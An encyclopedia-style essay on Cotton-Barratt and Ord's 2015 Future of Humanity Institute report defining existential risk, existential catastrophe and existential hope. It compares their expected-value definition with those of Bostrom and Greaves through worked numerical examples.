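# Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" (2015)

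## The report and the two definitions it found wanting

An existential risk is, roughly, a threat to humanity's whole future, such as an asteroid big enough to kill everyone or a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, and people who work on such threats have used it since without fully agreeing on what it covers. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue that two existing definitions each fail in a particular imagined case, and they propose their own, based on the loss of expected value. They also describe the opposite kind of event, one that makes the future far more promising, and call the chance of such an event "existential hope".

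Cotton-Barratt and Ord both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that Bostrom founded in 2005 and that closed in April 2024. Cotton-Barratt also belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The institute published the four-page paper as Technical Report #2015-1. According to the institute's *Archived Papers* page, the series was for work "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" to suit a journal. This paper contains no formulas, so it was presumably included because it was brief. Oxford's repository dates *Existential risk and existential hope* to 1 January 2015, which is probably a placeholder. Cotton-Barratt was already calling the report "recent" on 10 January, in a forum post titled *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause?* (2015). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced it in *new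 reports on the philosophy of existential risk*, together with a companion report on which risks to work on first.

### Risk, catastrophe and expected value

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists several technical senses of "risk", including an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, and its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "existential catastrophe" for the terrible event itself and "existential risk" for the chance of one. A risk can therefore exist even if no catastrophe follows, or even if none was possible. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts this as an existential risk given what anyone knew at the time, although the feared outcome was physically impossible.

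The term that needs defining is therefore "existential catastrophe". An existential risk is the chance of such an event, so anything unclear about what counts as a catastrophe is also unclear about the risk. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves takes the same starting point in her survey of possible definitions eight years later, *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She finds it "relatively clear" that an existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, but much less clear what makes an event an existential catastrophe.

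Expected value is a weighted average, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Getting wet is worth 0 to the walker, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Carrying it is worth 5 whether or not it rains, so the walker should take it.

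If the walker leaves it behind, the walk will turn out to be worth either 0 or 10. The 4 measures how good the prospect is before anyone knows which. The expected value of the future is the same sum, with whole futures of humanity in place of wet and dry walks. It falls as soon as good futures become less likely, even if the bad ones are still a long way off.

### Drawing the line at extinction

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition (i) draws the line in the simplest place, at extinction. It counts an event as an existential catastrophe only if it "causes the end of existence of our descendants". They like this definition because it marks a natural division, anyone can understand it, and every extinction event should certainly count. A LessWrong reader commenting on the paper's announcement pointed out that extinction also doesn't depend on any moral theory, and the co-author who replied agreed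 that this was a point in the definition's favour. Whether anyone is left alive is a question of fact, so people with quite different values can agree on the answer.

Definition (i) sensibly refers to our descendants rather than to the human species. A definition about the species would cover cases that nobody should mind. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines *Homo sapiens* evolving over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. Our own species would then be extinct, but the outcome looks desirable, and definition (i) does not apply because the new species would be our descendants. The definition does, however, lack a time limit. Greaves observes that humanity will eventually die out, if only through the heat death of the universe, and that only dying out early is catastrophic. Read literally, definition (i) covers even the last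 event of a long and splendid history. Adding the word "premature" would fix that.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate a deeper fault in definition (i) with their Example A. A totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, so there is no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years. Then a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades, and nobody survives. Under definition (i), the existential catastrophe is the eruption, since that is what ended our descendants' existence. But humanity had lost most of what it had to lose thousands of years earlier, when the regime became impossible to remove. After that, something was going to cause extinction eventually, and it hardly matters that it was a volcano.

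The mistake becomes apparent if only one of the two events can be prevented. Preventing the eruption would let the regime carry on until the next disaster, while preventing the takeover would let humanity have thousands of years of free history and everything that might have come from them. A term meant to identify the events most worth preventing should therefore apply to the takeover.

A defender of the extinction definition could appeal to the word "causes", but this defence depends on details of the story that are easy to change. A free civilisation might have settled other planets by then, in which case the takeover was itself a cause of the extinction and definition (i) covers it. Bostrom makes a similar point in his later work, noting that a civilisation stuck at a low level of technology might not outlive the habitable Earth. But if the regime builds shelters against volcanoes and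 keeps its subjects alive for exactly as long as a free humanity would have lasted, the takeover brings extinction no nearer, and the loss is just as great.

Besides dictatorships, Greaves raises the problem cases of a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, and of extreme climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. Some people also doubt that extinction would be so terrible, for instance because they give reducing suffering a very strong priority over increasing happiness. Greaves suggests that many of them would still want a word for permanent worldwide tyranny.

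Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that the simple definition describes something that already has a good name, "human extinction". They advise people to say "extinction risk" wherever that phrase will do, because everyone understands it, whereas "existential risk" is jargon. A reader of Cotton-Barratt's forum post agreed, saying that "existential risk" had at first sounded like something from existentialism. The advice was relevant in 2015. Torres quotes the Cambridge centre's website as explaining an existential risk as a threat to the existence of our entire species, which is an extinction risk.

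### Bostrom's definition

Both of Bostrom's definitions of existential risk cover more than extinction. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he cites the 2002 paper for the definition but rewords it. The part about extinction now reads "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", where "premature" means before humanity reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. If humanity realises a good part of its potential and then succumbs to the heat death of the universe, Bostrom calls that an existential success. The part about cases where intelligent life survives now reads "the permanent and drastic destruction of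 its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" is new, and Bostrom accepts that it makes existential risk partly an evaluative notion.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition (ii) is Bostrom's 2013 wording, copied exactly. Their footnote misquotes the title of his paper, giving "Reduction" instead of "Prevention". The institute's website had the same error in its entry for the paper in December 2015. The error doesn't affect the argument. It matters slightly more that Bostrom defines existential risk but not existential catastrophe, so readers have to assume that the catastrophe is whatever event the risk is a risk of.

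Taken that way, the definition gives the right answer in Example A. When the regime comes to power with no possibility of escape, it drastically and permanently destroys humanity's potential for desirable development, so the takeover is the existential catastrophe, and the volcano destroys only what little potential remained. This result is unsurprising, because regimes of this sort were among Bostrom's own examples from the start. In 2002 he described a world government protected against insurrection by advanced surveillance or mind-control technologies, and in 2013 he added that such techniques might make a regime's overthrow impossible.

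### A slight chance of escape

For most threats people worry about, the choice of definition makes no difference. An asteroid that wipes out intelligent life is an existential catastrophe under all of them, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord grant that the definitions will agree much of the time. They differ in more unusual scenarios, such as Example B. A totalitarian regime takes control of the earth, as before, but there is a slight chance that humanity will one day escape, and whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition.

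Suppose the case is not an existential catastrophe, because escape is possible and the loss may not be permanent. Then the definition excludes a near-certain loss of almost everything humanity might have achieved, although we have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent existential catastrophes. If the case does count, and humanity escapes after some centuries and recovers completely, then an existential catastrophe took place without a permanent loss, which contradicts the definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that Bostrom's wording does not settle the case and that either answer has strange consequences.

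Bostrom's papers support Cotton-Barratt and Ord on this point, though they don't cite the relevant passages. In 2002 he classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as "endurable" rather than existential, because humanity could eventually recover. If any chance of recovery is enough, the regime in Example B is endurable too. Yet in the same paragraph he counts worldwide dark ages as endurable only if they are transitory, and by that test we can't classify the regime until we know whether it ends. The 2013 paper doesn't settle the question either. One of its classes of existential risk covers futures that are "irremediably" flawed, meaning that nobody could feasibly fix them later, and a tiny chance of escape might well not count as feasible. Elsewhere he writes that a small population surviving in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology unused, would be an existential catastrophe "if not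 reversed", which again makes the classification depend on what happens later.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not consider the answer that nobody knows yet whether the takeover in Example B is an existential catastrophe. Greaves discusses a similar case, an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks permanent but might prove short-lived, using a definition on which an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. People living just after the takeover could say that it was very probably an existential catastrophe, but they could not be certain. Anyone who had worked to prevent it would still have been reducing existential risk. Greaves thinks this is a reasonable way to use the words, and it weakens the argument from Example B, because the risk is the reason to prevent the takeover, whether or not it turns out to be an existential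 catastrophe. However, on this definition nobody could ever be sure that an existential catastrophe short of extinction had happened.

Later the same month, Torres raised a different objection to "permanent". If a civilisation were crippled for a billion years and then recovered, the damage would not meet the definition because it eventually ended. Recovery comes extremely late in this case and is unlikely in Example B, but in both cases the word "permanent" excludes an enormous loss from the definition.

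Cotton-Barratt and Ord explain the problem by saying that "potential isn't binary". Entering the regime seems to curtail humanity's potential without eliminating it. This criticism of Bostrom is a little too quick, since "drastic", like "curtail" in the earlier version, already allows for losses of different sizes. But his wording doesn't clearly account for likelihood. If humanity's potential is the best future still open to it, then a slight chance of escape leaves that potential intact, because a free and flourishing future is still possible. If each future instead adds to humanity's potential only in proportion to its probability, then most of the potential was lost when the regime took over, even if humanity happens to escape centuries later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord chose to weight futures by probability, which is why they turned to expected value.

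## Existential catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition (iii) describes an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...". The first readers seem to have seen a slightly different wording. In January 2015, people discussing the paper's announcement on LessWrong quoted the definition as the loss of "most expected value", as did Cotton-Barratt and Ord's colleague Anders Sandberg in a blog post, *Existential risk and hope* (2015). The stored copy of the paper now has "a large fraction", so Cotton-Barratt and Ord presumably revised it. This wording sets no exact threshold, so an event that destroyed 40% of expected value might count, whereas "most" requires a loss of more than half.

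### The regime in numbers

In Example B, a regime takes over and leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. Suppose that before the takeover humanity has an 80% chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise a future worth 0, so the expected value is 80. Life under the regime is worth 0, but there is a 5% chance of escaping and regaining the old prospects, so the expected value after the takeover is 0.05 × 80 = 4. Humanity has lost 76 out of 80, or 95%. If the rulers later close the escape route, the expected value falls from 4 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that the takeover and the closing of the escape route are two separate existential catastrophes.

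Unlike Bostrom's definition, definition (iii) clearly counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens. If humanity later escapes, expected value rises, but the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe.

Each loss is measured as a fraction of the expected value just before it, which has some odd results. The takeover reduces expected value by 76 and closing the escape route reduces it by 4, so preventing the takeover is worth nineteen times as much, although both events are existential catastrophes. In Example A, a volcano ends an inescapable regime. If life under that regime is worth slightly more than nothing, say 1, then the takeover reduces the expected value from 80 to 1 and the eruption reduces it from 1 to 0. The eruption destroys all the remaining value, so it is also an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to apply the term to the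 takeover rather than to whatever ended the regime, but they also wanted to include all extinction events, and in this case the two aims conflict. A series of smaller losses can also destroy most of the expected value without any of them being an existential catastrophe. With a threshold of half, this happens if four events each destroy 20% of the remaining expected value, reducing it from 80 to about 33.

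An event can be an existential catastrophe under this definition even if humanity's prospects later recover, because expected value depends on the prospects at the time. When a LessWrong reader asked for an existential catastrophe that had already happened, a commenter suggested the prehistoric eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, which by the commenter's account left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans. Judging by the world today, the reader doubted that humanity had lost most of its value. But if the eruption raised the probability of extinction to 90%, it destroyed most of the expected value, even though our ancestors survived.

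Judging events by their prospects also avoids a problem with judging them by their results. Greaves imagines that helping someone across the road slightly changes who is born later and, through a chain of accidents, leads to a permanent global dictatorship a century afterwards. If an existential catastrophe is any event that in fact brings about an enormous loss, then helping the pedestrian was one. Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange", since it wouldn't give anyone a reason to stop helping pedestrians. An expected-value definition generally avoids this result, because refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster.

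Another commenter worried about very unlikely but very valuable futures. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth 10,000 and a 99% chance of one worth 10. The expected value is 109.9, and an event that rules out the better future reduces it to 10, a loss of 91%. Yet everyone's life may go on much as before, and the commenter was not sure that "catastrophe" was the right word. A reply in the thread said that Bostrom has this kind of case in mind. Humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, and most of the expected value may depend on it. Getting stuck without further progress should therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people go on to live good lives. This is consistent, but it means people could live through an existential catastrophe without noticing anything wrong.

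### Whether bad news is a catastrophe

If astronomers found a comet heading for Earth, people might lower their estimate of the future's expected value from 80 to 4. The LessWrong user VAuroch objected that this change of opinion itself meets the definition of an existential catastrophe, and that the paper fails to distinguish it from an actual one. Someone else pointed out that we should then keep our expected value high by not looking into existential risks. That would be terrible advice, because finding the comet early may be the only way to deflect it. Nor should we expect ignorance to keep the value any higher, because for anyone who weighs evidence consistently, the possible good news and bad news average out in advance to no change.

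Cotton-Barratt and Ord tried to avoid counting discoveries as catastrophes. They write that they have objective probabilities in mind, and one of them explained in a LessWrong reply that they chose these for that reason. Discovering a comet that is already on its way does not change the objective probability that it will hit Earth.

A reader then asked where objective probabilities come from. The co-author answered that the question has a large literature and that the paper is deliberately neutral between theories, but personally thought of an objective probability as something like an average of many hypothetical observers' subjective probabilities. The reader replied that averaging opinions about imaginary situations was garbage in, garbage out. The co-author admitted to not having worked the idea out, and suggested forgetting the word "objective" and imagining an outside observer who is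 well but not perfectly informed.

The result then depends on how much this observer knows. If the world is deterministic and the observer knows everything, the actual future always has a probability of 1, so its expected value never changes and there are no catastrophes. If the observer knows only what we know, the discovery of the comet is a catastrophe again. Suppose instead that the observer knows the paths of comets and asteroids, but not everything. If an asteroid is certain to hit the Earth and nobody can deflect it, the expected value for this observer is already close to zero years before the impact. The impact itself then destroys almost no expected value, even though Cotton-Barratt and Ord open their paper with the example of an asteroid that wipes out intelligent life.

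Cotton-Barratt and Ord's view is compatible with Bostrom's treatment of the first atomic bomb, though the two may seem opposed. Bostrom holds that we have to base our decisions on subjective risk, but he is talking about the risk of a catastrophe, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord are talking about the catastrophe itself.

### Greaves's formula and the secret lock-in

Greaves tries to do without objective probabilities. She starts from evidential probabilities, those that a person's evidence supports, whether or not the person works them out correctly. They vary between people and change as evidence comes in. For this reason, she argues, we can't define a catastrophe as an event after which somebody's evidential expected value is lower. Extinction wouldn't count as a catastrophe under that definition, since nobody would be left to have any evidence, but a mere discovery would.

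Her alternative is to take the probabilities at a particular time and ask how they would change on the supposition that the event occurs. In one version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)].

Here E(V) is the expected value given the present evidence, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the loss that C involves, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. The threshold α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90%, allows that 50% would also be reasonable, and accepts the vagueness because the concept itself is vague. In Example B the loss is 80 − 4 = 76. If extinction is worth 0, it would mean a loss of 80, so the takeover qualifies because 76 is more than 90% of 80, which is 72.

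The comparison with extinction fills a gap in definition (iii), which doesn't specify whose expected value is at stake. Suppose that aliens we never meet will have lives worth 1,000 in total. The expected value of everything is then 1,080, and human extinction would destroy only about 7% of it. In Greaves's formula, the value of the aliens' lives appears in every term and cancels out. The subtraction also removes the need for a natural zero point. Without a natural zero, fractions of expected value make no more sense than calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

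Deciding how to suppose that C occurs is harder. Greaves tests two methods on a case she calls Secret lock-in, in which a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. Only the dictatorship's inner core knows that advanced AI has made the regime impossible to remove. Let D be the event of humanity discovering this. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and D is only the discovery of it.

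The first method is conditioning, the ordinary way of updating on evidence. Suppose the public evidence gives a 10% probability that the regime is locked in, an outcome worth 0, and that otherwise it will fall and the old prospects, worth 80, will return. The expected value is 0.9 × 80 = 72. Now let D be the emergence of strong evidence that raises the probability of lock-in to 99%. The expected value conditional on D is 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, so D is an existential catastrophe by the formula.

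The second method is counterfactual imaging. We ask what would happen if D occurred, keeping everything that D doesn't cause as it is, rather than what D would be evidence for. If the regime can be overthrown, evidence to the contrary would be misleading and would not make the regime invincible. The probability of lock-in therefore stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 72, and D is not a catastrophe. However, if the news made people abandon a resistance that could have won, imaging would include that loss, because D would have caused it.

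Greaves takes the distinction from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. People who recommend taking both boxes evaluate the choice by its effects, as imaging does. Greaves prefers imaging for catastrophes too, though she concedes that this makes little difference in practice. Anything we did to make discovering a lock-in less likely would also make good news about the regime less likely.

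Greaves also considers a definition closer to the paper's "objective probabilities". It compares the objective chances before and after the event, and takes them from a higher level of description than fundamental physics. At that level, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics is deterministic, and President Kennedy could put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery drops to nearly zero when the regime takes over, whether or not anyone knows it, and the later discovery does not change it. But chemistry, psychology and social science are all higher-level descriptions, and it is unclear which should supply the chances. This seems to Greaves an unhelpful complication, so she slightly prefers evidential probabilities.

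The choice between chances and evidential probabilities is closer than that suggests. On the evidential version, the verdict on the secret takeover depends on how we describe the event. If it is "a dictatorship takes over", and the evidence suggests that such regimes usually fall, the expected value drops only from 80 to 72. If it is "a dictatorship that nobody can remove takes over", the expected value drops to 0. With chances, the verdict is the same under both descriptions. The undetected asteroid, however, is a reason to prefer evidential probabilities. Until somebody sees it, the expected value given the evidence is 80, and it drops to 0 when we suppose that the asteroid hits.

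Evidential probabilities also have trouble with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. Greaves supposes that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and that people have known it ever since. In 2023 their evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it occurred doesn't change the expected value, and the formula implies that it is not a catastrophe. One response is to use the probabilities from before the takeover happened, or before it became inevitable. Greaves adds that philosophers of science have a similar problem with old evidence. If a theory gains support only when scientists learn a fact, it is puzzling how a fact they knew before anyone proposed the theory can support it. She thinks that problem must have a solution, and she expects the same solution to work here. Using the earlier probabilities seems sufficient for the dictatorship, and it matches how people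 ordinarily talk about past disasters.

### Futures worse than nothing, and futures without limit

The example so far assumes that life under the regime is worth 0, the same as extinction. Life under a cruel regime could be much worse. If it is worth −50, with the same 5% chance of regaining prospects worth 80, the expected value after the takeover is 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × 80 = −43.5. The takeover therefore reduces expected value by 123.5, about 154% of the original 80. It is awkward to call this a "fraction" when it is greater than one, but the takeover clearly qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

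When the rulers later close the escape route, the expected value falls from −43.5 to −50, and it makes no sense to ask what fraction of −43.5 humanity has lost. Greaves's formula also gives wrong answers. From −43.5, extinction would be an improvement of 43.5, so the threshold becomes negative: 0.9 × (−43.5) = −39.15. An event that changes nothing involves a loss of 0, which is greater than −39.15, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. So does a reform that raises the expected value from −43.5 to −10. Greaves warns that her benchmark works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, and leaves open what should replace it otherwise. Her warning mainly concerns moral views on which extinction is not so bad, but a cruel enough regime creates the same problem for people who think that extinction today would be terrible.

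One repair is to compare every loss with a fixed standard, such as the expected value of 80 that humanity had before the takeover. Closing the cruel regime's escape route then reduces expected value by 6.5, about 8% of the standard, and harmless events no longer count as existential catastrophes. But in the original example, closing the escape route reduces expected value by only 4, or 5% of the standard, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to count that as a second existential catastrophe.

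Sandberg raised a different problem in his blog post. If there is no limit to how good the future could be, and the probabilities of enormous values shrink too slowly, the expected value can be infinite or undefined. Suppose the future is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the sum, so the expected value is infinite. Now suppose an event gives humanity a 99% chance of immediate extinction and otherwise leaves its prospects unchanged. Each possibility now adds 0.01, but the sum is still infinite, so it is hard to see how definition (iii) would count the event as a loss.

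Sandberg's own example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so thick that it has no average. Cutting off its upper half removes all the best futures, which is obviously worse, but there is still no finite average to compare. He suggests using stochastic dominance instead. One prospect dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching each level of value, and a higher probability for some levels. In the example with endless doubling, the probability of a future worth at least 8 falls from 1/4 to 1/400, and the probabilities for all other positive levels fall in the same proportion, so the prospect before the event dominates the one after it.

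Stochastic dominance can show that an event made things worse, but not how much worse. An event with a 1% chance of causing extinction also leaves a dominated prospect, and nobody would want to call every such event an existential catastrophe. It also can't rank many pairs of prospects, such as when one offers a safer future and the other a better chance of a magnificent one. Sandberg notes that there are many kinds of stochastic ordering and that the right one probably depends on what we value. Greaves uses expected value because it is the orthodox choice, and invites readers who prefer another decision theory to substitute its measure of how good a prospect is. That works only if the other theory also provides a way to tell when a loss is large.

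### Losses that come to an end

Definition (iii) drops Bostrom's requirement that the loss be permanent. Greaves tests this with a deliberately unrealistic case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates more people than we would expect to live after 2200, and their lives are nothing but torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and everything returns to normal after 2200. If the suffering is worth −80 and the rest of the future is still worth 80, the total is 0, the same as if humanity had gone extinct. The sadist's act is therefore an existential catastrophe under definition (iii).

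It would clearly be horrific enough. Greaves's reason for possibly excluding it is practical. The threats people actually worry about would lower the value of the whole future, and a definition that mentions this directs attention to them. Her preferred definition therefore requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", using evidential probabilities, imaging and the comparison with painless extinction.

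Restoring "permanent" could bring back the problem with Example B, since the loss ends if humanity escapes. Greaves can avoid this by applying the word to expectations at the time of the takeover. The prospects for every later century are then much worse than before, even though humanity escapes in one possible future. In the sadist's case, the prospects for the centuries after 2200 are unchanged, so the loss is not permanent. But if the recovery of Torres's civilisation after a billion crippled years was certain from the start, its loss is not permanent on this reading either, however much of its expected value lay in those years. Definition (iii) as Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote it would count both cases as existential catastrophes.

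## Existential eucatastrophe and existential hope

If humanity escapes from the regime in Example B, its expected value rises from 4 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord came across this kind of event while working out their definition of an existential catastrophe. They call it an existential eucatastrophe, an event that "causes there to be much more expected value after the event than before" (definition iv). An existential hope is the chance of such an event, or "upside risk on a large scale".

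### Tolkien's happy endings and the origin of life

J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" by adding the Greek *eu-*, meaning "good", to "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn. He used it for the unexpected turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. The Tolkien Estate explains that the turn has its full effect only if disaster was close and believable. Escaping from a world dictatorship fits this description, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main historical example, the origin of life, does not, since nobody was in danger before life began. In *On Fairy-Stories* (1947), Tolkien calls the happy turn "a sudden and miraculous grace: never to be counted on to recur", but Cotton-Barratt and Ord think we should seek existential eucatastrophes, just as we try to avoid existential catastrophes.

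Cotton-Barratt and Ord also count the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence as existential eucatastrophes, but only to the extent that these were not inevitable. The condition matters because expected value already includes whatever is bound to happen. If a young planet has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing life, and the future of a living planet is worth 80, its expected value is 0.08 before life arises and 80 afterwards. If life is certain to arise, the expected value is 80 both before and after.

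The same consideration came up when a reader of Cotton-Barratt's forum post suggested two great future advances: whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human mind on a computer) and automating all the work needed to keep everyone comfortable. According to a reply in the thread, both would massively increase expected value in the medium term, but their long-term effect was unclear because we would expect to develop them at some point anyway. Skoglund and elteerkers (2023), in *Existential Hope and Existential Risk*, attribute the reply to Cotton-Barratt and take it to mean that neither advance would be a eucatastrophe. This is a little stronger than what he wrote, which was that he wasn't sure.

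Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give a general category, which is successfully passing a "great filter". Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, observes that the space around us looks dead. He lists nine steps from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe, beginning with the right kind of star system and continuing through simple cells, sex and tool-using animals to humanity's present state. As far as we can see, nothing around any of a billion trillion stars has completed them all. At least one of the steps must therefore be extremely improbable, and the Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops almost everything from getting through. If the early steps were easy, the hard one is probably still ahead of us, so he thinks evidence of alien life would be bad news.

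A planet has only a small chance of passing such a step, which is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord count passing it as an existential eucatastrophe. But it is hard to tell which steps were improbable. Hanson imagines someone with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, even though one is ten times as hard as the other. By the same reasoning, we can learn very little about how hard a hard step was from how long evolution took to pass it. The fossil record would look much the same whether the origin of life multiplied the planet's expected value by a hundred or by a trillion.

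### Gains without a ceiling

If no future is worse than nothing, an event can destroy at most 100% of expected value, but gains have no such limit. In Example B, the takeover reduces expected value by 95% and the escape increases it by 1,900%, although both change it by 76. Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't say how much "much more" is. Greaves proposes an increase "comparable to or greater than" the existing expected value, or roughly a doubling, and mentions that one could instead require an increase of many times that value. Doubling is much easier from a low starting point. Under the doubling standard, a reform that raises the regime's prospects from 4 to 8 would be an existential eucatastrophe, while one that raises a free humanity's prospects from 80 to 120 arguably would not, even though it adds ten times as much.

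The lack of a ceiling also means that a reckless gamble can be an existential eucatastrophe. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's LessWrong announcement imagined that an alien craft passed our solar system a few thousand years ago, looking for intelligent life, and that we have ten years left to call it back. The aliens might well destroy the Earth, or they might "pull us up" to their level of civilisation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they destroy us, and that otherwise our future is worth 2,000. Calling them back raises the expected value from 80 to 200, so the call is an existential eucatastrophe under definition (iv), although it will probably kill everyone. People who find this absurd may be objecting to expected value, under which a large enough gain can outweigh almost any risk.

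Surviving a disaster can also be an existential eucatastrophe. If the Toba eruption reduced humanity's expected value by 90%, say from 80 to 8, it was an existential catastrophe, and our ancestors' survival was an existential eucatastrophe, even though it left humanity's prospects no better than before the eruption. Greaves regards a similar result as an advantage in the case of a dictatorship with a small chance of escape. If the escape happens, we can use the two terms to say that avoiding the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, given the evidence at the time, and that the takeover turned out much less badly than expected.

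The danger after Toba may have passed gradually, though, with no single event ending it. If the expected value rose by about 26% a year for ten years, it climbed from 8 to 80 without doubling in any single year. In that case there was a catastrophe and a complete recovery, but arguably no eucatastrophe.

### Why a missed opportunity needs its own word

Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that in some ways their advice to seek eucatastrophes is not new. Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the best it could achieve, so on their reading, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is already a catastrophe. They want a separate word because we think more naturally about events than about non-events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, they find it clearer to speak of a eucatastrophe that didn't happen than of a catastrophe that lasts for billions of years.

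The example is not ideal, because Bostrom's definition is about intelligent life that originated on Earth, and a lifeless planet has none. Greaves gives a better example, the founding of the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet. This would be an event, whereas never founding one would not, so we might call the founding an existential eucatastrophe without calling its absence an existential catastrophe. A particular event that made settlement much less likely, such as a permanent ban on spaceflight, could still be an existential catastrophe.

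### When raising hope and lowering risk are the same act

Greaves uses a simple model to test whether existential hope gives people anything new to aim at. In the model, the future is far better if some proposition S is true than if it is false, but even if S is false, the future is far better than extinction. Suppose the future is worth 100 if S is true and 10 if S is false, and extinction is worth 0. The effect of learning whether S is true depends on how likely S was beforehand.

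| Probability of S | Expected value now | Change if S happens | Change if not-S happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | +45 (82%) | −45 (82%) |
| 95% | 95.5 | +4.5 (5%) | −85.5 (89.5%) |
| 5% | 14.5 | +85.5 (590%) | −4.5 (31%) |

Suppose a large loss means losing at least half. If S has a 50% chance, S is an existential eucatastrophe and not-S is an existential catastrophe, so making S more likely both raises existential hope and lowers existential risk. At 95%, S is almost the status quo and hardly improves anything, so working for S only reduces risk. At 5%, the reverse is true, and working for S only increases hope. Under the stricter 90% threshold that Greaves also considers, not-S never qualifies as a catastrophe, since the largest possible loss is 90 out of 100.

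However, raising the probability of S by one percentage point adds 0.9 to the expected value whether the probability was 5%, 50% or 95%, so the work is equally valuable in all three cases, whatever we call it. Skoglund and elteerkers suggest that, other things being equal, work that both reduces risk and increases hope should take priority over work that only reduces risk by the same amount. They therefore think AI safety may deserve more attention than nuclear security, since safe AI could also bring great benefits. That is right if the benefits are an additional gain. But at 50% in Greaves's model, a single gain of 0.9 is both a reduction in risk and an increase in hope, and it would be a mistake to count it twice.

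Another difficulty with trying to increase existential hope is that making a good event more likely can lower it. If a resistance movement in Example B raises the chance of escape from 5% to 95%, the expected value rises from 4 to 76 while the regime is still in power. The escape itself then adds only 4, so it no longer counts as an existential eucatastrophe. If escape was the only eucatastrophe available, existential hope in the literal sense has fallen to zero, just when people have most reason to be hopeful. In general, if no future is worse than nothing, an event that multiplies expected value by twenty can't have a probability above 5%, because a higher probability would have made the expected value higher to begin with. It makes more sense to aim for the good event, or for expected value itself, than for a high chance of a eucatastrophe.

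Cotton-Barratt and Ord believe that some people are already pursuing existential hope. They say that people who identify and avert specific threats are reducing existential risk, while those who try to make the world "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes are increasing existential hope. In their LessWrong announcement, they describe the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, as reducing risk, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), despite its name, as increasing hope. They add that MIRI is also increasing hope if it is aiming to build a safe AI.

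Greaves finds the connection between robust preparation and eucatastrophe "obscure". If the obstacles ahead are further dangers, preparing for them is an indirect way of reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt partly concedes this in his forum post, where he gives more long-term focused governance as an example of something to hope for and says that its benefit may come from lowering existential risk. Establishing such governance can still meet definition (iv). If better institutions would raise humanity's chance of reaching a future worth 100 from 20% to 80%, establishing them would quadruple the expected value. Greaves is right that this gain consists entirely of reduced risk, so "existential hope" here describes a different way of reducing risk rather than a separate goal.

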